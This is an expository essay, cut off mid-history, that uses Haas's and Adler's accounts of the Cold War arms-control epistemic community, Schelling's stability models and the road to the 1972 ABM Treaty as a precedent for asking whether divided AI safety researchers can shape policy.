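# Cold War arms control experts as a precedent for divided AI safety experts

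## What an epistemic community is, and why the arms control case matters

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments with conflicting interests sometimes settle on the same policy for a technical problem. The explanation is that their officials took advice from the same kind of expert. The arms controllers of the Cold War were American scientists and strategists who, from the late 1950s, favoured negotiated and unilateral steps to make nuclear war less likely. They disagreed about disarmament, how many weapons to keep and how to plan for their use, but they shared a theory of how a nuclear war might start. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that reflects this theory. The case fits poorly with the usual assumption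 that experts have to agree to have influence, since a minister who hears two answers can pick whichever suits.

### Haas's definition

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Members of an epistemic community may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but Haas requires them to have four things in common. He mentions Keynesian economists, who want governments to spend more when private spending falls short, as a group that might qualify.

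1. Principled beliefs, meaning values that give members a reason to act. Keynesians regard mass unemployment as an evil that a government ought to prevent.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how a policy would change it. Keynesians trace slumps to a shortfall in total spending and expect public money to fill the gap.
3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria that the members themselves set for weighing claims to knowledge. Keynesians would try to settle a dispute with national accounts and statistical models, and a show of hands among voters would not move them.
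4. A common policy enterprise, meaning shared practices aimed at a set of problems, presumably because members think that human welfare will gain. Keynesians advise treasuries on when to run a deficit.

A profession is broader than an epistemic community. Economists share methods and a stock of knowledge but not political values, so on Haas's account economics as a whole does not qualify, though a school within it may. An interest group has a cause and a programme but no agreed account of how the world works. In the long dispute over whaling, Haas separates the scientists who studied whales from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against it. He thinks the scientists would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence disproved their causal beliefs, while the lobbies would carry on.

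A community could meet every part of Haas's definition, persuade several governments and still be mistaken. Its experts judge evidence by the group's own standards, and Haas is interested in their influence on policy.

### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas says such a group gains influence in three steps, which he calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Officials face uncertainty when they lack either the facts of the situation or the general knowledge to judge what each option would lead to, not just when they don't know a rival's intentions. It often takes a crisis or a shock for them to notice what they lack, and they then turn to specialists.

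The specialists interpret a process for officials by describing how it works, how it connects with other processes and what will probably follow from a given policy. This interpretation can change what officials take their country's interests to be. The specialists can also rule out some options before officials choose.

An epistemic community's ideas become institutionalised when its members take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, and their way of seeing the problem becomes routine there. Officials in one country may then influence officials in another. Haas argues that cooperation that starts this way can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

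Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. But he adds that experts brought in for these reasons have occasionally steered policy in directions the leaders hadn't planned. He also accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what any group of experts can achieve.

Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into contending factions, politics has tended to settle the issue more than technical merit has. This poses a difficulty for the arms control case. He does allow for argument within a community, even intense argument, when new information arrives and members eventually reach a new consensus. But his account fits less well when members act together without resolving their disagreements.

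### Adler's study of the arms controllers

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), published in the same issue of the journal, made the arms controllers a standard example. Adler argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared understanding and practice of nuclear arms control. Leaders on both sides had no nuclear war between two armed powers to learn from, so their expectations of such a war, and of how anyone might control it, depended heavily on theories and abstract models, which the arms controllers made.

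Adler justifiably puts "scientific" in quotation marks when he describes this work. The economists among the arms controllers drew on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses, and many of the physicists drew on years in wartime weapons laboratories. Neither group could test its main propositions, because that would have required a nuclear war. Of Haas's four criteria, the arms controllers therefore look weakest on shared standards of validity. It is hard to imagine what evidence would have made them withdraw from the debate in the way Haas expects.

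The community was also national. The other papers in the issue mostly studied experts who worked across borders from the start, such as the atmospheric scientists behind the 1987 ozone agreement. In Adler's account, a group inside one country developed the ideas, and that country's government adopted them as its basis for negotiation before they became the starting point for an agreement with a rival.

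Adler describes this as an evolution in five stages, using a framework he took partly from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how concepts change. The first stage is variation, when competing ideas about a problem are in circulation. In 1946, the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of American forces must from then on be to avert wars, while William Borden published a book that assumed a country could fight and win a nuclear war. The second stage is innovation, when experts work some of these ideas into a new and usable theory. The third is selection, when a government adopts one theory over its rivals, for political reasons as much as intellectual ones. The fourth is diffusion, when the theory spreads to experts and officials elsewhere, in this case in the Soviet Union. The last is effective modification, when the idea has changed what governments do and what they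 expect of each other, which Adler thinks happened with the 1972 treaty.

The scheme is useful mainly because it separates three steps that people tend to conflate: inventing a theory, getting one's own government to select it, and persuading governments abroad. A group can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The scheme also puts Adler at odds with structural realists, who explain what states do by the distribution of power among them and would expect two evenly matched superpowers to strike some such bargain with or without a theory.

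Haas's definition leaves open how much coherence an epistemic community requires, and Adler thought his case bore on that question. He writes that the arms controllers were really "an aggregation of several factions" with common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. One way to read this is that coherence is relative. People who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and people who wanted to be able to win a war with them, disagreed with any arms controller more than the arms controllers disagreed with one another. If that is right, we should ask what a divided group of experts disagrees about, and whether they agree on enough for a government to act on.

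### Bombers, missiles and the language of deterrence

Understanding the arms controllers' arguments requires some background on nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union planned to deliver them mainly by long-range bomber. By the early 1960s both were adding submarine-launched missiles and intercontinental missiles, which could travel from one country to the other in about half an hour. These weapons differ in how easily an enemy can destroy them before use. Bombers parked on a few airfields are easy targets, missiles in hardened underground silos are harder to destroy, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find.

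A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Suppose a country has 200 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 180. The remaining 20 are its second-strike capability, and they could still do great damage to cities. When each side can destroy the other's society even after being attacked, the situation is called mutual assured destruction. Counterforce is the practice of aiming at the opponent's weapons instead of its cities.

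An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system consists of radars and interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Although it sounds purely protective, a rival could see it as preparation for a first strike. Interceptors that would be hopeless against 200 missiles might cope with the 20 that survived such a strike and were fired in reply.

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons, with abolition as the usual goal. Arms control means limits and practices that make war less likely or less destructive while the weapons remain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces the rationale for arms control to the economist Thomas Schelling's point that war is not a zero-sum game, because enemies can both gain by avoiding a war that neither wants. The two aims can conflict. A supporter of disarmament would like to scrap missile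 submarines along with all other weapons, but an arms controller may want both sides to keep them, because a force that can survive an attack gives neither side a reason to rush to strike first.

### From Sputnik to the ABM Treaty

- 1957: In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that it had built as an intercontinental missile. In November the Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that American bombers were vulnerable to surprise attack. Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.
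- 1958: Western and Soviet-bloc experts met twice in Geneva, in the summer on how to detect nuclear tests and late in the year on how to prevent surprise attack.
- 1960–61: The main American books on arms control theory appeared, among them Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and a collection that Donald Brennan edited, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
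- 1962: The Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war.
- 1963: Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- 1967: At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American side pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and he refused. In September the United States announced a limited ABM system of its own.
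- 1969: The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki in November.
- 1972: On May 26 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow. It allowed each country two ABM sites with at most 100 interceptors at each.

Arms control theory was in print by 1961, more than ten years before the ABM Treaty and well before the two arsenals were of similar size. Fujimoto and Benz, in their short history, treat arms control as a response to the instability that decades of building bigger and more numerous weapons had produced. That is a reasonable description of when treaties were signed, but not of when the theory appeared. The gap between the theory and the treaty gives Adler something to explain, but it does not settle whether the theory caused the treaty or was simply already available when the two governments wanted one.

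### Why people ask the question about AI safety

AI safety researchers work professionally to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including situations in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct them. They work in AI companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies. Some of what they do looks a lot like a common policy enterprise. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what researchers from around the world agree on about safety research, in the hope of helping governments manage the risks. It is less clear whether AI safety researchers amount to an epistemic community. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, found that the concept fitted a broader group fairly well: everyone who works on AI or campaigns about its effects. He also reported scepticism that experts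 on military AI were coherent enough to do what the ABM community had done. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues raised nearly the opposite concern. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), it found that the AI safety field, with its roots in the effective altruism movement, had formed an epistemic community whose close networks and shared jargon brought it influence but also a risk of everyone thinking alike.

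*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI governance. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development, and that people disagree about what the risks are. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases aren't closely similar, since it can teach us why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Most of these objections concern the technology and count against copying a treaty or an inspectorate. But the objection about disagreement points to a similarity, because arms control experts disagreed too.

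## What the arms controllers agreed on and what they disputed

Most earlier writers on deterrence had imagined an aggressor who weighed the possible gains and losses and decided to attack. The arms controllers worried more about a war that neither government wanted, in which each side attacked because it feared the other was about to.

### The fear of being second

By October 1957 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the American nuclear bombers, was keeping up to a third of them ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, describes how this alert made the bombers harder to destroy on the ground but created a danger that crews, with only minutes to react, would respond to a false alarm. Under SAC's safeguard, called "fail-safe", the bombers would fly to a fixed point and continue only on a further order. When SAC's commander explained this to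 the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for an attack and launch their own. The same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets might sight each other over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun.

Thomas Schelling, an economist then on leave from Yale, spent that spring in London writing about the same problem. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

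The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, whose later edition, Schelling (1980), sets out his first model as a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Schelling keeps h below 1, so even a successful surprise attack is worse than peace. Let P be the chance that the opponent attacks against its own interest, through accident or madness. On average, holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so holding back is better only if P is less than 1 − h.

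Schelling sets h, the reward for striking first, at 0.5, which means each side can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance of an irrational attack by the other. If h were 0.9, any chance above 10 per cent would lead a peaceful government to attack. A government that wants peace therefore has a reason to reduce the reward for striking first, including its own, because an opponent who sees that it is tempted to strike will try to strike before it does. Schelling compares the two sides to partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

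However, this game didn't produce the spiral of fear that Schelling was looking for. Below the threshold nobody attacks out of fear, and above it both sides attack at once. So he built a second model around warning systems, which can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that fears attack makes its system more sensitive. That raises the chance that it will start a war by mistake, which gives its opponent more to fear.

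Whether the fear settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, for illustration, that each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half of any increase on the other side. A scare that initially adds 1 percentage point to one side's chance will end up adding about 1.33 points in total before the process stops. If each side answered every increase with a larger one, the chances would keep rising. Schelling's condition for a stable balance is that the product of the two rates of response is less than 1.

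### Weapons that both sides should want

If the advantage of striking first makes each side more afraid of an attack, the remedy is to remove that advantage. Schelling explained this with a Western gunfight. When either man can kill the other, each gains by drawing first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain much by hurrying. Similarly, two countries that can destroy each other are in a stable position only if each could still do so after being attacked. The arms controllers came to speak of crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first, and of arms race stability when neither side gains by building more weapons. The term strategic stability covers both.

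Schelling accepted some conclusions that a supporter of disarmament would have found perverse. He thought that measures against surprise attack should give protecting weapons priority over protecting people. An air defence that gave Chicago an even chance of surviving would be discouraging, but one that saved a large share of the bombers might be enough for deterrence. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. He even thought Americans should be glad if Soviet missile submarines were hard to find, although the US Navy had to look for ways of detecting them.

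He compared the arrangement to an exchange of hostages, in which each country's population serves as security for its government's good behaviour. On this view, a weapon that can kill people but can't hit the other side's missiles is defensive.

The claim that defences can be dangerous follows from the hostage argument. If peace depends on each side's ability to destroy the other's cities after being attacked, a system that protects cities makes peace less secure. Defences around missile silos have the opposite effect, since they help the missiles to survive. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) even suggested that more nuclear testing would have a point in its favour if it made silo defences practicable. Someone who accepted the theory could therefore support an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that protected silos and oppose one that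 protected cities, even if the two used similar interceptors.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, each side has 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. The attacker fires one warhead at each of the victim's silos.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 10 |
| Warheads that arrive | 100 | 100 |
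| Missiles the victim has left, on average | 20 | 20 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 90 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses all its missiles and the victim still has 20. With ten warheads per missile, the same attack leaves the attacker with 90 missiles in reserve. It could also send two warheads at each silo, which would take 20 missiles and leave the victim with about 4. Putting more warheads on each missile is enough to make a first strike attractive, even if neither side has more missiles or better aim, and each side knows that the other can make the same calculation.

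If each missile again carries one warhead, but the attacker has 20 interceptors that never miss, they stop all 20 of the victim's surviving missiles and the attacker's cities are untouched. If the other side had fired all 100 of its missiles first, the same interceptors would have stopped 20 and let 80 through. The interceptors therefore protect a country much better if it strikes first than if it waits. A rival can't tell from the hardware whether the owner plans to strike first.

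Multiple warheads complicate the case against defences, because the technology that makes silos vulnerable also works well against a defence. Twenty surviving missiles with ten warheads each could send 200 warheads, and 20 interceptors would stop a tenth of them.

These averages make the attack look more reliable than it is. Even if the 0.8 is right, anywhere from 12 to 28 missiles could easily survive, and if the true figure is 0.6, about 40 would. No government has ever tested an attack on this scale. Schelling thought this uncertainty was worth preserving, and saw a ban on large nuclear tests as one way to keep both sides from learning how well their missiles would work against hardened silos. The victim might also launch its missiles on warning, so that the warheads hit empty silos, but that brings back the danger of false alarms.

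Schelling assumed that each missile carries one warhead with an even chance of hitting its target, and that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. To get it below that number, an attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. (For N missiles, the figure is N times the base-2 logarithm of N/100.) The larger the two forces, the harder it is for either side to gain a decisive lead by cheating. Schelling said this was too simplified to make a strong case for arms races, but he thought it showed that fewer weapons are not always safer.

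That conclusion depended heavily on the technology of the time. With ten warheads per missile, an attacker could deliver those 2,400 warheads with 240 missiles, less than a third of a force of 800. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that each carried three independently aimed warheads.

### Disarmament never, or disarmament later

Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* takes its account of the factions from Robert Levine, an economist who worked at Harvard and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. One faction thought that disarmament was futile and that experts should concentrate on making the nuclear balance safer. The other wanted disarmament eventually, once a stable balance had made it less risky for governments to begin. Both factions, which we might call the sceptics and the gradualists, counted as arms controllers.

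Levine's book, *The Arms Debate* (1963), covered a much wider range of opinion. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Debate* describes his map of opinion as a horseshoe, with opponents of war at one end and opponents of Communism at the other. He also separated people who wanted to change the whole international system from "marginalists", who wanted to change policy within it. A letter to The New York Review of Books defending the book explains that he put Schelling and himself in the broad middle of the marginalists. The anti-war marginalists cared about political freedom but doubted that military power did much for it, so they ranked peace first. Unlike the other two groups of marginalists, the anti-Communist marginalists treated war, at every level of violence, as a continuation of politics.

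The letter answered a hostile review in The New York Review of Books by Marcus Raskin, who had served on the National Security Council staff. Raskin thought Levine had failed to provide the dispassionate comparison he had promised. This worry is fair, since the middle of a spectrum tends to look sensible when the person who defines the spectrum holds a middle position.

The arms controllers had at least three serious disputes:

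- Force levels: The electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner and others hoped that each side could manage with a small, well-protected force. Schelling's arithmetic gave a reason to prefer larger ones. Critics of the arsenals spoke of "overkill", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Myth of Overkill* came from a RAND author who had himself attended international disarmament conferences and advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
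- Disarmament: Schelling doubted that anyone could coherently improve both sides' ability to retaliate as a first step towards abolishing it. Gradualists thought that frightened governments would never disarm, so that making them less frightened had to come first.
- Doctrine: The experts disagreed about what nuclear weapons were for, apart from deterring a nuclear attack. Schelling wanted to make accidental war less likely, but he also developed the idea of "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deliberately raises the risk of war to make its opponent back down. Wilson reads this as a shock to a system that Schelling believed was stable enough to take it. Not everyone who wanted stability wanted to spend it that way.

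Even so, the two factions could support much the same programme for the next few years without agreeing on where it would eventually lead. Schelling suggested that negotiators might get rid of weapons that were exposed to attack, keep the two sides' missile sites far enough apart to reduce their accuracy, agree on traffic rules for aircraft near the North Pole, and prepare ways of reassuring each other in a crisis. Sceptics could support each of these measures because it made a first strike less tempting. Gradualists could accept that reason and add that the measures would get the two governments used to dealing with each other.

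Schelling disliked this ambiguity. He complained that people usually defended any limited measure as a step towards disarmament, when measures against surprise attack were meant to preserve a nuclear striking force. His argument was more logical, but the vagueness was politically useful because it let people with different hopes sign the same recommendation. It could last only until both countries had large forces that could survive an attack. The sceptics would then have most of what they wanted, while the gradualists would still be waiting for disarmament.

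The arms controllers agreed that the question to ask about a weapon was whether it made striking first more attractive, but they did not agree on the answer for particular weapons. Reconnaissance satellites might warn a country of an attack, or they might show an attacker where to aim. Submarines were good at surviving an attack, but they could also approach a coast and fire with little warning. Schelling expected experts to disagree about nearly every specific proposal and their answers to go out of date quickly.

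### Where the common language came from

The main terms came from outside military thought. Wilson (2025), in an extract from his book *Strange Stability*, traces "deterrence" to criminology, where it meant preventing crime through fear of punishment. Lawyers brought it into the nuclear debate, beginning with Senator Brien McMahon in 1951, and within a few years it was the central term in American security studies.

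Wilson argues that the idea of "stability" came from Schelling's training as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s, although people usually trace it to game theory. Schelling spent the summer of 1957 at RAND, which did a lot to develop game theory, and at his colleagues' suggestion he put perhaps a hundred hours into a textbook on it, *Games and Decisions*. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the game most often compared to the nuclear standoff, each player does best by attacking whatever the other does, so there is no stability to find. Schelling's second model works like his early models of national income, in which two quantities keep adjusting to each other. Its test for stability is whether one curve crosses the other from below, a test he had used in a 1947 article on economic growth.

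Wilson's evidence about the mathematics is convincing, but it's less clear that the policy needed the mathematics. Wilson points out that other strategists took up the word and attached it to plans they had worked out years earlier for protecting bombers.

The 1958 Surprise Attack Conference gave the experts a practical problem to work on together. Five Western and five Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva from November 10 to December 18. The Western delegations wanted a technical discussion of how each side could observe the other's forces, while the Soviet side also wanted to discuss reducing forces in Europe. The conference ended without an agreement, but American scientists and strategists had closely studied what inspection could do while preparing for it.

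Schelling concluded that inspection couldn't do much without limits on the weapons. Missiles left little time to pass on a warning. Inspectors who knew where all the bombers were would also know when a storm had grounded them and left them open to attack. A warning might not help the country that received it. The country could put extra bombers in the air, but they would eventually have to land, and the enemy could wait until they did. Schelling thought a government in that position should use the few days it had gained to negotiate. By 1960 he credited the attention to surprise attack with much of a recent change in thinking about arms control.

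In the summer of 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a study on arms control near Boston, and that autumn its journal, *Daedalus*, published a special issue on the subject. Donald Brennan, a mathematician, edited the issue and included the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament, as well as Herman Kahn of RAND and Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb. Schelling's essay in the issue proposed a field that covered all military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely or less violent. It might call for more weapons, fewer weapons or different ones. Such collaboration didn't require trust, and Schelling thought the two sides would reach an understanding more easily if they admitted they had none. It didn't always require a treaty either. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing without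 signing anything, each expecting the other to resume if it did.

Three books followed in 1961: Brennan's expanded collection from *Daedalus*, *Strategy and Arms Control* by Schelling and Morton Halperin, and *The Control of the Arms Race* by Hedley Bull, who worked in Britain. A joint faculty seminar at Harvard and MIT regularly brought physicists and social scientists together, so people who had met at a summer study kept arguing with each other for years. Wilson remarks that one could tell most of the later history of arms control as a series of arguments over which policies were stabilising. People who wanted fewer missiles and people who wanted more now both argued that their policy would be stabilising.

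### The rival camp

The arms controllers' rivals expected war to come from American weakness. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, made an early case for this view in NSC-68, a secret 1950 paper on American strategy. He warned that once the Soviet Union had enough atomic bombs to cancel out the American advantage with a surprise attack, it might be tempted to launch one. People who held this view thought the United States should stay ahead and be able to destroy Soviet weapons, to limit the damage in a war and to convince Soviet leaders that they would lose it.

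The arms controllers and their rivals both wanted to deny the Soviet Union a successful first strike, but they disagreed about whether the United States should be able to carry one out. The rivals thought this ability would make Soviet leaders more careful, while the arms controllers thought it would make them more likely to fire early in a crisis. The answer depended on what Soviet leaders wanted and feared, and in 1960 neither camp had good evidence about that. American superiority might well have kept the peace if Soviet leaders were waiting for a chance to attack, but it made war more likely if they were mainly afraid of being attacked.

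Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In 1956 his group completed studies that found American bomber bases dangerously exposed and recommended shelter, dispersal and faster take-off. In his RAND essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he attacked the popular belief that two countries with nuclear weapons will automatically deter each other, which he attributed to Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger and George Kennan, among others. Schelling recommended the essay to readers who thought American forces were safe. When a US Air Force magazine printed it in 1959, the editors mentioned that Wohlstetter had advised the American delegation at the Geneva conference on surprise attack.

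Adler nevertheless puts Wohlstetter with the rivals, and other scholars draw a similar line. Amadae, a political theorist, cites Robert Jervis, who grouped Wohlstetter with Kahn and Colin Gray as strategists who planned for the use of nuclear weapons. Amadae describes Schelling as a defender of mutual assured destruction. Wohlstetter agreed with Schelling that vulnerable forces invite attack, and he adopted the language of stability soon after Schelling introduced it. But according to Wilson, he saw a constant Soviet threat to strike first and thought that keeping deterrence stable would take endless, expensive effort. He was less worried that American strength might frighten the other side. Adler's placement makes sense if membership in the arms control group depends on the policy someone works for, but Wohlstetter would be one of its founders if membership depended on beliefs about what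 makes a first strike tempting.

Brennan, who had edited the *Daedalus* issue, moved from one camp to the other. By the late 1960s he was at the Hudson Institute, a think tank he had helped Kahn establish, and was arguing for missile defences. He popularised the acronym MAD for mutual assured destruction in 1971 because he thought the policy deserved the name, and he opposed the ABM Treaty the following year. He still believed that a nuclear war could start by accident and that agreements with Moscow could be useful, but he rejected the idea that a government should leave its own people exposed on purpose. Schelling's comparison with hostages had made the moral problem plain from the beginning, and Brennan eventually decided that it was too serious to accept. He thought both countries would do better to build up defences and rely less on threats to destroy each other.

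### An "imaginary" science

Adler calls nuclear strategy an "imaginary" science because nobody had ever seen a nuclear war. Engineers could test a missile's accuracy or measure how much blast a silo would withstand, but nobody could test the important claims, which were about how leaders would behave with minutes to decide.

He adds that believing such a theory can partly make it true. If leaders in both countries come to believe that a secure force gives them time to wait, they will build submarines and harden silos, and in a crisis they will be slower to fire. If they come to believe instead that the side with more counterforce weapons will win, they will build those weapons, and each side will have good reason to fear the other.

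The theory is self-fulfilling only within limits. An unprotected bomber is an easy target whatever anyone believes about it, and American leaders couldn't make the theory come true by themselves if Soviet leaders held a different one. Being self-fulfilling also makes the theory harder to check. If no war happens, an arms controller can credit secure retaliatory forces, a rival can credit American strength, and a third person can credit luck.

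Wilson goes further than Adler and argues that strategists chose the idea of stability rather than discovering it as a fact about the weapons. Schelling chose it because it suited the mathematics he knew, and Wohlstetter and others chose it because it gave them a technical reason for policies they already favoured. These motives should lower our confidence in the theory, but they don't show that it was false, since a model chosen for such reasons can still be accurate. Wilson's account also suggests why the idea spread so easily among people who disagreed. They could use the word "stability" without following Schelling's equations, and Wilson thinks many of them did.

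### Whether they meet Haas's criteria

The arms controllers clearly shared beliefs about causes, which is one of Haas's four criteria for an epistemic community. Sceptics and gradualists both thought that vulnerable weapons and mutual fear could start a war nobody planned, and that governments could reduce the danger by changing the weapons and how they deployed them. These beliefs also separated them most clearly from their rivals.

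The arms controllers had fairly few values in common. They all wanted to prevent nuclear war, and they were all willing to cooperate with an enemy they distrusted. But some put peace above every other aim of arms policy, while others saw arms control as a way to improve national security. Schelling accepted holding whole populations hostage as a way of keeping the peace, but in the end Brennan did not.

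The arms controllers meet Haas's policy criterion if a common enterprise means a common set of practical measures, which is close to how he puts it, but they would not if it meant a common long-term goal. Haas doesn't say how far ahead members have to agree, and whether this group meets the criterion depends mostly on that.

The arms controllers only partly meet the criterion of shared standards of evidence, which is the hardest one for them. They commonly stated their models explicitly and counted the weapons that would survive an attack, and this could settle some arguments. Anyone who claimed that a large bomber force was safe simply because it was large had to answer Wohlstetter's calculations. But they had no agreed way of finding out how many surviving weapons it would take to restrain a frightened government.

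The arms controllers' rivals might fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community equally well. Schutte's *Casting Net Assessment* applies the term to the Cold War network around Andrew Marshall, a former RAND analyst who spent decades comparing American and Soviet military strength for the Pentagon. If more than one group of strategists qualifies, meeting the definition can't explain why the US government acted on the arms controllers' theory and not on another.

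## How the ideas became American policy

The US government acted on the arms controllers' theory partly because many of them worked in government. Their rivals did too, and the Air Force had more support in Congress than any group of professors had. But from 1957 on, presidents could get a second opinion on a weapon from scientists who worried about surprise attack and accidental war.

### Posts and agencies

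Eisenhower's first full-time science adviser was James Killian, the president of MIT. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, replaced him in 1959. Both men chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members mostly kept their university jobs and came to Washington for a few days at a time. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, by the Harvard biochemist Doty (1972), borrows a description of such committees as a "parallel communication network" inside the government. A junior official or an outsider could get an idea to the President without first persuading every layer of a department. The Pentagon got a senior scientist of its own in 1958, when Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, became its first Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

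More arms controllers took full-time posts under Kennedy. Jerome Wiesner became science adviser, and the economist Carl Kaysen joined the National Security Council staff. When Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, Kennedy chose William Foster to run it. Foster had led the American delegation at the 1958 conference on surprise attack. The agency could pay for research and draft negotiating positions, but it was small, and its proposals had to get past the Pentagon.

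It mattered who worked in the Pentagon, particularly in its Office of International Security Affairs, which handled foreign policy for the Secretary of Defense. Kennedy's first head of that office was Paul Nitze, from the rival camp. Schelling turned down the job of Nitze's deputy for arms control and recommended his friend John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor. McNaughton took the job, and ran the whole office from 1964 until his death in 1967. Schelling's co-author Morton Halperin joined the office in 1966.

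Robert McNamara, who came from the Ford Motor Company to be Secretary of Defense, at first favoured a counterforce strategy. In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, he said that in a nuclear war American forces should aim at Soviet forces and spare the cities, an approach he had taken from RAND analysts. The Air Force then used the speech to ask for more missiles, since a counterforce plan needs new weapons whenever the enemy adds targets. Pentagon studies in 1964 suggested that the Soviet Union could offset American defences and shelters for much less than they cost the United States. By 1965 McNamara was judging American forces by their second-strike capability, which he called "assured destruction". In 1968 he defined this as the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

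The arms controllers seem to deserve some credit for this change, since they had urged it for years and McNaughton was one of McNamara's closest aides. But McNamara also needed a reason to refuse the Air Force more missiles, and assured destruction gave him one because it implied that at some point the country had enough. He might have found a similar rule without the arms controllers.

### Why doves and hawks could both accept it

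In September 1961 Kennedy told the United Nations that his goal was general and complete disarmament. He was also speeding up two missile programs, the long-range Minuteman, based in underground silos, and the submarine-launched Polaris. Arms control made these policies look less contradictory, because officials could use the gradualists' argument that secure missiles would make it easier to disarm later.

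Doves therefore saw a test ban, a new agency and regular talks with Moscow as a first step. Hawks could support the same measures because nobody was asking them to give up a weapon they valued, and they could even use the theory to argue for buying more weapons that would survive an attack. The theory also left open how many missiles to buy. Wiesner and others in the White House thought several hundred Minuteman missiles would be enough, the Air Force wanted thousands, and McNamara settled on 1,000. All of them could defend their figures as a secure deterrent.

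*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) makes this point more generally. People who blame war on interest groups want disarmament, people who blame the weapons want stability, and people who blame aggressive states want their own side to have the advantage. Maurer argues that they have never firmly agreed on what arms control is for, and that the successful agreements served several purposes at once.

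The historian Benjamin Wilson takes a darker view of the same flexibility. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, he says that the scientists always argued for more research and development to make better weapons, and worked hard to show that disarmament was unrealistic. They said that nobody could verify it, and that the first country to rearm in a disarmed world would have a big advantage. Wilson points out that these arguments were convenient for the weapons laboratories and contractors many of the scientists worked with. Whatever their motives, a defence secretary could employ such advisers without fighting his own department.

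### The hotline

In the late 1950s several people, including Schelling and the State Department's head of policy planning, Gerard Smith, suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, campaigned for the idea in 1960. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) dates the first unsuccessful attempt to 1958.

Four years later the idea had still made no progress. On July 23, 1962, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he planned to set up an emergency telephone line to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. According to Realtime1960s, a website that retells the period's news day by day, Kennedy said he did not, and that the problem was a difference of viewpoint and not, for the moment, communications.

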